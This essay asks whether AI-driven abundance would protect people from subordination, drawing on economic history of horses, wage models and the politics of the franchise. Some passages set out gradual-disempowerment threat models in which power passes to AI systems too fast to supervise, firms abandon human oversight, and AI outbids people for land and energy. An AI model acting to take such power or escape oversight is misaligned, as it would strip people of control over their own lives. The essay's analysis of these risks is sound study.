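# Why material abundance might not protect people from subordination to AI

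## What abundance is said to solve and what the critics mean by standing

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), material abundance means having enough energy and goods to give everyone a high standard of living at trivial cost to the economy. The heads of several leading AI companies expect their technology to achieve this within a few decades. Software would do most mental work and robots most physical work, and output would far exceed today's. The forecast often comes with a hopeful inference that if there is plenty for all, neither the people who own the machines nor the machines themselves will have much reason to deprive anyone, so the fear of ending up under their power seems misplaced.

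Critics of this inference mostly accept the forecast of abundance, at least for the sake of argument, but doubt that abundance determines who holds power. People whose work nobody needs could be healthy, housed and entertained and still have no say over the terms on which they live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), one of the most developed statements of this worry, describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that requires no sudden machine takeover. In October 2026, CBS News brought the idea to a general American audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

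### Three versions of the hopeful argument

People who put their trust in abundance do not all mean the same thing, and an objection to one version can leave another untouched.

The simplest version of the abundance claim is that there will be enough for everyone. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made this claim to reporters at the White House on 29 September 2026. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Musk thought the most likely result of AI and humanoid robots was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income. The phrase plays on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. Musk added that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back, questioning how people would get access to the care. Musk responded about employment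 instead, saying that jobs have always changed.

Musk has held this view since at least May 2024, when he told a Paris conference that there was an 80% chance of a future in which nobody needs a job and there is no shortage of goods or services (Fox Business, *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*). He later wrote that saving money would become pointless because there would be no poverty. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also predicts "radical abundance", though Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he expects a turbulent decade first. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and reasoned that with those two and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

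A more ambitious version of the argument holds that AI will not need what humans have, because energy and space are vast. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could collect the rest would gain almost nothing by taking people's farmland and cities. The premise about energy has prominent backers. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis spoke of fusion reactors and their promise of "almost unlimited renewable clean energy". But Hassabis and Altman were talking about what cheap energy would do for people. The claim that plentiful energy would lead AI systems to leave people alone appears more in informal argument about AI risk than in the executives' own statements, and it assumes that a system with a great deal stops having uses for more. Such abundance is also distant. In a July 2026 interview summarized in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman named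 chips and electricity as the main physical limits on OpenAI's plans.

The last version holds that supporting humans will take almost nothing from machines or their owners, even if they have other uses for resources. In his 2025 essay, Altman argues that once machines build the data centers, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of the electricity it runs on. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* describes similar reasoning from Musk, who expects robots to produce so much that prices fall until everyone can afford a good life. If a decent life for everyone takes a fifth of today's output, the same goods would take a five-hundredth of the output of an economy a hundred times as large. A party in control that cared about people even slightly would presumably provide that much.

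This seems the best of the three because it requires so little generosity, but it still requires some, and somebody has to pay. Musk wants the state to pay. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* quotes a post in which he calls for "checks issued by the Federal government". Fortune (2026) noted that when he promoted a universal high income in 2024, he offered no details on how it would work.

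Some of the optimists attach conditions of their own. Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, predicted enough wealth for everyone to have what they need, but also warned that power would shift further from labor to capital and that most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen; The Decoder quotes its warning that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that AI could raise the quality of life for everyone. Yet Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. These hopes depend on tolerable institutions as well as abundance, and the critics ask whether abundance would help to preserve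 those institutions.

### The critics' reply

Abundance concerns how much exists, while standing concerns who decides and whose claims courts and officials enforce. A person or group has standing if it can securely make claims that others must respect and take part in decisions that affect it. A guest in a mansion may eat far better than a tenant in a small flat. But the tenant has a lease and can go to court if the landlord changes the locks, whereas the guest has to leave if the host asks.

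A guest with nowhere else to go is in a worse position, one close to what the critics mean by subordination, which means living under the power of a party one cannot check, replace or leave. The definition deliberately leaves out how well that party behaves, because a guest who cannot leave is captive even if the host is kind. Republican political theorists have developed this idea under the name of domination.

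Critics reply that even if AI produces an enormous quantity of goods, whoever or whatever controls the machines, energy and land that produce them will have the final say in who gets what. Ordinary people can now put pressure on those in control because firms need their work and their custom, and governments need their taxes and cooperation. If AI systems come to supply all of this, people lose most of that leverage, much as horses did when engines took over their work. What people receive would then depend on the goodwill of the party in control, or on rules that party may be strong enough to change. Greater output makes it easier for that party to be generous, but it gives people no way to insist on a share.

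Two terms from economics make the middle of this chain more precise. *Bargaining power* is the ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. An *outside option* is what a party gets if there is no agreement. Suppose a nurse could earn $250 a day at another hospital, and her employer would have to pay $400 a day to replace her. Any wage between those figures leaves both better off than parting, and the nurse can push for a wage closer to $400 by threatening to quit. If a machine can do the same work for $40 a day, the employer will no longer pay her more than that, and threatening to quit gives her little bargaining power. The other hospital can buy the same machine, so she also loses her $250 outside option.

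Abundance could in principle repair the nurse's position. If cheap robots and solar panels let a household live comfortably on its own land, its outside option would be excellent and it could refuse bad terms from anybody. Whether abundance does this depends on its form. A robot that the household owns and can run without permission improves its outside option, but a monthly payment that another party can stop does not. Musk's remark about saving matters for the same reason. Savings are useful when other arrangements fail, so a person who gives them up because they expect a high income always to arrive is trusting whoever sends it. OpenAI's stated aim to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work) raises the same issue. OpenAI presents this as a way to empower people, and it might well be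 one, but the company can switch off a system that runs on its servers.

One objection to this argument is that votes, courts and property titles would survive a fall in wages, so a majority that had lost its jobs could still vote itself an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these explicit controls exist. But they claim that institutions have also served people implicitly, because economies and states could not function without human participation, and that the explicit controls would weaken once this was no longer true. They point out that no known society has been able to do without human participation. This explains why people overlook its importance, but it also means that the claim has not been tested directly, so the case has to rest on theory and partial parallels.

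### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start from how large a part people play in the economy today. In the United States, the labor share, the fraction of an economy's total income that goes to human work, has stayed around 60% for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. These percentages cannot be added together, because the first measures who earns the income and the second measures what the output is for. Together they describe an economy in which humans mostly produce things for other humans, and most consumers have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI takes over the work, then by default the money stops flowing mainly to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want.

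The qualifier "by default" matters in that sentence, because consumer spending also comes from pensions, dividends and government transfers and so need not fall in step with the labor share. The figures measure how much of the economy passes through human hands, not how much control ordinary people have over it. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this, which is why they separate two outcomes.

In *relative disempowerment*, humans keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income might maintain living standards even as the labor share falls toward zero. Suppose total output is 100, of which households buy 70. Output then grows fiftyfold, to 5,000, and household purchases triple, to 210. Every family could be three times as rich, but households would buy only about 4% of output, down from 70%.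 The other 96% might go into computing infrastructure and projects that no human chose. The authors think people living through this change could fail to notice it, because the economy would be thriving by the usual measures. The authors consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct most resources toward its own ends.

This will not persuade someone who cares only about living standards. An optimist could reply that 210 is three times 70, and that nobody has a right to a fixed share of a growing total. The reply has some merit, but it would be stronger if the 210 were secure.

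*Absolute disempowerment* is the outcome in which humans cannot secure even basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe two main routes to it. In the first, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If household incomes triple while the price of land and energy rises tenfold, households can afford less than a third as much land or energy, even if entertainment has become much cheaper. In the second, markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because human customers account for too little demand to be worth serving. Both routes begin with humans having a small share of the economy, so relative disempowerment could become absolute. But it need not, and showing that people would lose influence is far from enough to show that they would starve.

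*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's course and of any realistic means of regaining it. The paper notes that this could coincide with survival and "material prosperity", but that delegation alone does not amount to it. People who hand decisions to machines have not yet lost their standing if they keep the right to overrule the machines, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement.

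### Owners of AI and AI systems

People might become subordinate to the humans who own or command AI, such as shareholders, executives or officials, or to AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate often concentrates on a small group of humans gaining power. They want it to give equal attention to the possibility that much of that power passes to AI systems, whose work may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for anyone to supervise. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that harmful use by humans and loss of control over autonomous systems need separate arguments, because harmful use can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

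An argument about subordination to AI may not apply to subordination to the humans who own it. The claim that AI will not need what humans have, even if correct about machines, has no bearing on a human owner, who may want beachfront land, political office or deference. Fusion power makes none of these more plentiful. Other reassurances apply only to human owners, who breathe the same air as everyone else and have relatives who are not owners. Nobody can assume that an AI system has similar ties. History is also a better guide to human owners than to AI, because every ruling group on record has consisted of people.

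Subordination to machines and subordination to owners also call for different remedies, and Altman's 2025 essay proposes a step for each. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to keep superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. In the July 2026 interview he went further and called the attempt by a few people or companies to control AI the greatest current risk. A narrow success at the first step, in which AI obeys its owner rather than people collectively, could make the second harder. A perfectly obedient system would not rule people itself, but it would give its owner a workforce that never refuses an order.

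In practice the two cases may blend. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to rivals that decide faster and better without it. An owner who gave up oversight to compete would still hold title to the business, but a system would make choices that the owner couldn't follow and couldn't overrule without losing ground to competitors. A legal claim against that owner would help only to the extent that the owner controlled the system.

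## Why horses lost their work, and whether human wages could follow

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, when working horses had only recently disappeared from American farms and streets, to show what machines might do to people. Quotewise's *Wassily Leontief* quotes him reasoning that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that human labor would therefore lose its place in production as the horse had. His forecast looked sound in 1982, when American unemployment topped 10%, but as the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts, unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed well below that level. Median real wages have barely risen since 1979, but they have not fallen, and most economists now dismiss the analogy.

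They may be right, but a failed forecast does not settle the matter. Many similar forecasts about horses failed before their work finally vanished, and anyone predicting its end in 1900 had 150 years of evidence against them. When England began building many canals, around 1750, a horse towing a boat could move about 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart. Some observers concluded that the country would soon need far fewer horses, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways looked like a more serious threat. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. Yet goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and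 27.3 million by 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht, who rejects the analogy between horses and human workers in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026).

### How the tractor replaced the horse

The gasoline engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything a working horse did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the standard economic history of the change, reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, a drop of about 89%. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the whole US horse population had fallen 70% by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

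For a long time the tractor was a poor substitute for the horse. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow, but they could not work between rows of growing crops. In 1915, even a tractor maker's sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could work between rows, and rubber tires made tractors useful for hauling after they arrived in 1932. As late as 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and fewer than 5% had tractors but no horses or mules.

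Farmers had begun turning away from horses earlier than those figures suggest. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that by the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers were adding. Breeders anticipated the decline and cut back. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. By 1931, breeders were producing only half the colts and young mules needed to replace the animals that died. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Much of the decline in numbers came from this reduced breeding. Slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, and less than half even in the worst later year.

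Cheaper feed delayed the replacement of farm horses by tractors but did not prevent it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because of the tractor itself, and the price of a horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Together, these declines kept horses competitive for a while. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and the cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, which freed the rest for other crops.

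The fall in horse prices also spread faster than the machines did. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet the price of a horse there had already halved since 1920 because farms and cities elsewhere were getting rid of theirs. A worker's wages can fall in the same way if enough other employers have bought machines, even if the worker's own employer has not.

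### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists who think people will always have paid work usually appeal to comparative advantage. A party that is worse than its trading partner at everything still has a comparative advantage in the work where it is least far behind, and this makes trade worthwhile. Joel Mokyr and two other economic historians argued in 2015 that this principle "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy.

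*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests the principle of comparative advantage on a farm where a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plow should have the horse plow one acre and the tractor plow two. The horse's entire contribution is the extra 10 ton-miles the tractor can haul because it doesn't have to plow the third acre.

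A farmer keeps a horse only if the gains from its work cover its upkeep. Suppose hauling pays 20 cents a ton-mile, which brings in $2 a day, and the horse costs 75 cents a day in hay and another 75 cents in stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time. The horse is worth keeping. If tractors spread until hauling pays only 10 cents a ton-mile and hay costs half as much, the horse brings in $1 a day and costs about $1.13, so the farmer does better without it. The horse still has the same comparative advantage in plowing, and there are still gains from trade, but they no longer cover its upkeep.

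Textbook examples of this kind also hold the number of tractors fixed. A farmer who can buy more tractors will never pay more for a day of a horse's work than for the tractor time it saves, which is a fifth of a day for plowing and a tenth of a day for hauling. If a day of tractor time costs $5, the horse is worth at most $1 a day, and every improvement in tractors lowers that limit. AI systems should lower the same limit on the value of human work much faster, because copying a program takes minutes, while raising a worker takes about twenty years.

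The theory of comparative advantage does not guarantee that people and AI will each end up with tasks of their own. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo points out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that David Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, predicts only that at least one country will specialize. If one country is big enough, it produces both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In trade between people and AI, Restrepo expects AI to be the big partner.

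### Two ways to model the wage

The horse's output per day hardly changed, whereas people become more productive as their equipment improves. In a discussion below the essay on horse history, its writer sketches a small model that allows for this. Total output is

Y = A_h L^a K_h^(1−a) + A_r K_r

The first term is production by people. L is the amount of human work, K_h is the equipment people work with, and A_h measures how productive the combination is. The second term is fully automated production, where K_r is the capital used and A_r measures productivity. The exponent a, usually put at about two-thirds, is the workers' share of income from the first kind of production.

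Owners of capital place each machine where it earns most. In automated production, another unit of capital always earns A_r. Alongside people it earns (1−a)A_h(L/K_h)^a, which falls as each worker gets more equipment. Owners stop equipping people when the two returns are equal, which happens at

K_h/L = [(1−a)A_h/A_r]^(1/a)

In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit of work. Here that is aA_h(K_h/L)^(1−a). Putting the previous result into it shows that the wage is proportional to A_h^(1/a) divided by A_r^((1−a)/a). If A_h grows at a rate g_h and A_r at a rate g_r, the wage therefore grows at

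(1/a)g_h − ((1−a)/a)g_r

With a at two-thirds, the wage's growth rate is one and a half times g_h minus half of g_r. If human productivity improves by 2% a year and full automation by 10%, the wage changes by 3% minus 5%, so it falls by 2% a year and halves in about 35 years. If human productivity grew by 4% instead, the wage would rise by 1% a year. The wage stays constant when g_h is a third of g_r.

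In this model, everyone keeps their job, but wages fall because owners move equipment away from workers and into automated production, where it earns more. Cheaper goods do not offset the fall, because the model already measures wages by the goods they can buy. Extra saving does not help either, because automated production earns the same return however much capital is invested in it. The growth rates are assumptions, and the model leaves out anything customers want specifically from a person.

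Korinek and Suh (2024) model the process in more detail in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI means AI that can perform every task people can. They split work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, then harder ones as computing improves. Automation raises productivity and saving adds capital, both of which raise wages, but automation also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Wages tend to rise at first and fall later, sometimes abruptly. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labor and tasks that depend heavily on one another, total wages climb until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%.

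The paper simulates several futures. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages collapse some time before the end of that period. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With the paper's parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. In a milder case, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make labor scarce again.

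Restrepo finds that labor's share of income can vanish without a collapse in wages. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. Given enough computing power, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. A person then earns at most the cost of the computing needed to replicate their work, just as tractor time capped the value of a horse. Output grows with computing power while this cap stays fixed, so labor's share falls toward zero.

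He cites estimates that all the world's computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand human brains. By this crude measure, eight billion people still have far more computing power than the machines. He also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second, which would make the computing power of those eight billion brains negligible by comparison.

Even so, Restrepo shows that total wages would stay at or above their level before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their work would be worth at least that much.

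The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which capital already does much of the work and people earn a premium because machines cannot do the rest. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, where wages are at a level that is much easier to exceed. In his model, workers can also lose a premium suddenly, when AI learns the last task that only they could do. His guarantee applies to total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal.

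### What abundance would change

Restrepo's guarantee assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials. If the AI economy has uses for these too, people in the zone would have to match what it will pay, and they might not be able to. Restrepo considers the danger limited because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise. But that total could rise while the wages of a worker who owns no land fall. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When they add a resource in fixed supply that takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor loses its scarcity premium after 25, even in the scenario where some tasks always remain for people.

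Cheap energy alone would not solve the problem. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose a machine could do a person's job on 10 watts and cost almost nothing to build. No employer would pay the person much more than the price of 10 watts. Nobody could live on that at any energy price, because cheaper energy would lower the wage along with the cost of food.

But energy has a price only while someone else has a use for it. If land and energy were so plentiful that a household could take what it needed without outbidding anyone, it could live without a wage. The claim that wages will fall below subsistence therefore assumes that something people depend on will stay scarce. In the small wage model, that is equipment, since people without any produce nothing. Someone who expects abundance complete enough to end this scarcity can reasonably reject this part of the horse analogy.

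People lose bargaining power if they are cheap to replace, and abundance does nothing to prevent that. A rough measure of that power is how much output would fall if people stopped working. In a simple economy where labor earns 60% of income and production needs both people and capital (Y = L^0.6 K^0.4), output falls by about a third if half the workers stop and to nothing if they all do. In the long run of Restrepo's model, output is the sum of what people and computing power each contribute. If people contribute 1%, a strike by every worker on Earth would reduce output by only 1%. Workers might all earn more than they do today, yet threatening to stop work would give them almost no leverage. Restrepo writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." As computing power grows, output rises and the share that a strike could remove shrinks.

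### Whether people are as replaceable as horses

Many economists reject the analogy between horses and people. They argue that an engine beat a horse by about the same factor at every job, which made it a nearly perfect substitute, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. People and AI would therefore both gain by specializing, and each person would produce more as AI became more plentiful. They add that people, unlike horses, can use new tools.

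The history of farming does not support the first part of this answer. Tractors could plow long before they could cultivate row crops or do a horse's hauling, and Olmstead and Rhode give this as a main reason farmers kept both horses and tractors for decades. The tractor's uneven ability protected horses only until engineers closed the gaps. People can also produce more and still earn less, because the price of what they make can fall faster than their output rises.

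The point about tools is much stronger. By 1960 the tractor had replaced 23 million draft animals and about 1.7 million farm workers, but the workers could learn other trades. People have adapted this way many times, which in the wage model means that A_h kept growing. It is unclear whether A_h can keep up with A_r once machines can learn the new trades too.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, sets out three conditions that would all have to hold at once for people to lose their work as horses did. First, AI would have to be autonomous, meaning able to complete a job without any human action. Second, there would have to be more computing power than jobs to use it on. Third, creating new jobs for AI would have to be too expensive. Creating such a job involves turning a vague need into a task that a machine can attempt and a customer can pay for.

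Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of tasks worth $1 each, so an attempt is worth 80 cents on average. If preparing a task costs 30 cents, entrepreneurs will keep preparing tasks until computing power is scarce again. The computing for each attempt then earns 50 cents, and people earn a wage because their work saves computing. If preparation costs 90 cents, nobody prepares new tasks, spare computing earns nothing, and everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work. This corrects the simple horse story, which assumes a fixed amount of work. But even in the 30-cent case, it shows only that wages stay above zero, and they may still be too low to live on.

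Garicano's model gives the opposite result when AI is plentiful but cannot act alone. Every task then needs a person, and all the income goes to labor. Garicano's example is radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI systems were beating them on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs, because legal liability and the variety of real cases kept a person involved. Their bargaining power depends on the machines' remaining shortcomings and on rules that require a human.

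Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The protection would last as long as the people who write the rules chose to keep it.

### Whether customers will keep paying for people

Albrecht argues that when AI makes something cheaper, its customers have money left over, and human work disappears only if none of that money ever reaches a person. History supports his argument. In 1929 most American consumer spending went to physical goods, but about two-thirds now goes to services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. Industries that buy a lot of software pay 67% of the value they add to labor, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. To show how hard it would be for labor's share of income to reach zero, he imagines AI taking over 85% of the economy while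 people do at least 30% of the work in the rest. Labor would still earn at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30).

Albrecht calls this a lower bound, but it is only as reliable as the two percentages he assumes. Staying above zero is also a weak standard, since horses met it too, with nearly 3 million horses and mules still on American farms in 1960. His most useful point is that a smaller share of a larger total can be worth more. If output grew fiftyfold and labor's share fell from 60% to 4.5%, total wages would still be almost four times what they are now. Workers in that economy could be prosperous, but a general strike would only slightly inconvenience everyone else.

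In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell asks whether labor could even keep a large share of income. His subject is goods for which the human is part of what the customer wants, such as a live concert. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so the formula is hardly biased toward human work. But machine-made goods become plentiful, and each extra one adds less and less. With L fixed at 1, and prices in line with what an extra unit of each good is worth to the buyer, labor earns 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People who already have ten of everything would prefer one concert ticket to an eleventh of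 everything.

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero, mainly because machines would keep inventing new goods instead of making more of the old ones. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its maker controls the supply and many people love it, but it lost share because rivals kept bringing out new drinks. Human-made goods would face this kind of competition from new machine-made goods of all kinds. They also take time to enjoy, so a free concert by human musicians can be unappealing if machine-made entertainment offers a much better evening. And some goods that machines provide, such as weapons, may keep their value however many there are, because their value depends on having more than a rival.

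Albrecht replies that people want what others cannot have. He cites an experiment in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% but of AI-made art by only 21%. This suggests that people do prefer human work, but it is a single experiment about art, and Trammell's argument concerns goods that nobody has invented yet. Even if Albrecht is right that this preference would sustain human wages, people would be living on work that the economy could do without. If musicians went on strike, for example, their customers might miss them, but essential services such as electricity would continue.

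### Early evidence from the job market

The data from 2025 and early 2026 are mixed. Garicano cites payroll records that show falling employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but also a study of customer-support staff in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. Albrecht suggested in May 2026 that labor's share of income might be falling while total demand for labor was still rising. He also cited official projections of 5.2 million more American jobs between 2024 and 2034, with software developer jobs growing by 17.9%. But such projections extend past patterns, so they would not capture a sudden break like the ones Korinek and Suh simulate.

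The history of horses suggests that displacement would show up in hiring before it showed up in total employment. The number of horses remained high for years after farmers had put most of their new money into tractors, and the first clear sign of the change was that breeders stopped raising colts. The human equivalent would be a drop in early-career jobs while total employment holds up. Such a drop could also have other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring, so for now it is a reason to keep watching.

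### Property, purchases and votes

Horses never owned anything, bought anything or voted, so the gains from the tractor went to people, who spent them on things that people wanted. A person who loses a wage may still have savings, a pension and a vote for higher benefits. This difference is a strong reason to doubt that people would go hungry in a rich economy. But it doesn't show that wages would hold up, and people might have to live on something other than the value of their work.

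A survey at the start of 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States, well above the number on farms in 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode note that people kept almost all of them for recreation. Many of these animals probably live better than plow horses did, but their numbers and living conditions depend on what their owners enjoy and can afford. Unlike horses, people have property and votes, which are meant to protect them from that kind of dependence, but both rest on institutions that developed while economies and governments needed human work.

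## How needing people's work gives them political power, and what automation removes

A property title is worth something because courts enforce it, and a vote is worth something because the losing side leaves office. Critics of the abundance argument think governments have kept these promises partly because they could not function without the people who held the titles and cast the votes. The idea is easiest to see in a bargain between one worker and one employer, which economists often describe with a simple formula:

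worker's income = d_w + s(Y − d_w − d_e)

Here Y is what the two produce together, and d_w and d_e are the outside options of the worker and the employer. The expression in brackets is the surplus, which is how much more they get by working together than apart, and s is the worker's share of it. Suppose the two produce 100 together, while the worker could get 10 elsewhere and the employer could make 20 without the worker. The surplus is then 70. If they split it equally, the worker gets 10 plus 35, or 45, and the employer gets 55.

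Now suppose machines let the employer make 10,000 alone. The worker adds nothing, so there is no surplus to split, and the worker gets only the outside option, d_w, which is 10. Output has grown a hundredfold, but the worker's income has fallen by more than three-quarters. The employer could easily afford to keep paying 45, but the formula doesn't take into account what the employer can afford, so abundance helps the worker only if it raises d_w.

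A government is not an employer, but it too needs things that people can refuse to supply, chiefly work, taxes and military service.

### Work, taxes and military service

People's work gives them political power only if they can organize to withhold it. In *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Factory owners needed workers throughout this period, but most workers could not vote, Parliament banned their unions from 1799 to 1824, and the hand-weavers who lost their work to power looms had no way to claim a share of the gains. Still, it is hard to see what workers could organize around if their work were not needed.

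Irwin and colleagues also report that taxes on labor bring governments more revenue than any other source. They use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise, as a fraction of GDP:

labor share / (1 + ε × labor share)

The term ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and the labor share is 60%, a government can raise up to 37.5% of GDP from labor. If the labor share falls to 5%, the limit falls below 5% of GDP, and the government has to tax companies, capital or consumption instead. Workers who refused to pay would then have little effect on the government, but a large AI company that threatened to move abroad might win concessions.

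The evidence on military service is more direct. Many extensions of the vote, especially in the 20th century, came during or just after major wars. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that conscripts fight well only if they expect to gain something, so a ruling elite that depends on a mass army may promise them a share of the country's income. The elite has a reason to break that promise once the war is over, but giving soldiers the vote makes the promise believable.

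Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested part of this history in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), with data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railroads made mass armies possible in the 19th century, and that accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late 20th. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage examined inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, comparing rate changes in countries that widened the vote or mobilized for a mass war with changes elsewhere over the same years. Widening the vote made little difference, but mass mobilization led to much heavier taxes on large inheritances.

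That result suggests that voters made the rich share large fortunes mainly when the state also needed millions of soldiers, which should worry anyone who expects voters to redistribute the wealth that AI creates. But political rights have proved more durable than inheritance taxes. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Both still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, however, so this shows only that democracy can survive the loss of one kind of leverage.

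### Why elites extended the vote

In the 19th century, the elites who ran most Western countries gave the vote to people who would predictably use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this with a model in which the elite fears revolution and cannot make believable promises.

The model has a poor majority and a rich elite that holds all political power. In most years the poor cannot organize a revolt. Occasionally they can, perhaps because of an economic crisis, and a revolt would then succeed but destroy part of the country's wealth. The elite can respond by giving the poor money or the vote. It cannot tax without limit, because very high taxes would make people leave the market and produce at home, where the state cannot tax them.

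Suppose a poor family earns 1 a year, and transfers funded by the highest workable tax would raise its income to 2.2. A successful revolt would give it 2 a year from then on, and a revolt is possible in one year out of five. In such a year, the elite can offer the full transfer. But the family knows that payments will stop once the danger passes, so it expects an average of only 1.24 in later years (0.2 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1) and would do better to revolt. The elite can prevent this by extending the vote. The poor majority will then set the highest workable tax every year, giving the family 2.2 a year, more than it would get by revolting.

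If the poor can threaten revolt more often, they become less likely to get the vote. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the family can expect about 2.08 in an average later year from transfers alone, so the elite can pay transfers and keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the 19th century while a narrow elite went on governing. In the model, the elite pays such benefits only while the poor can threaten revolt.

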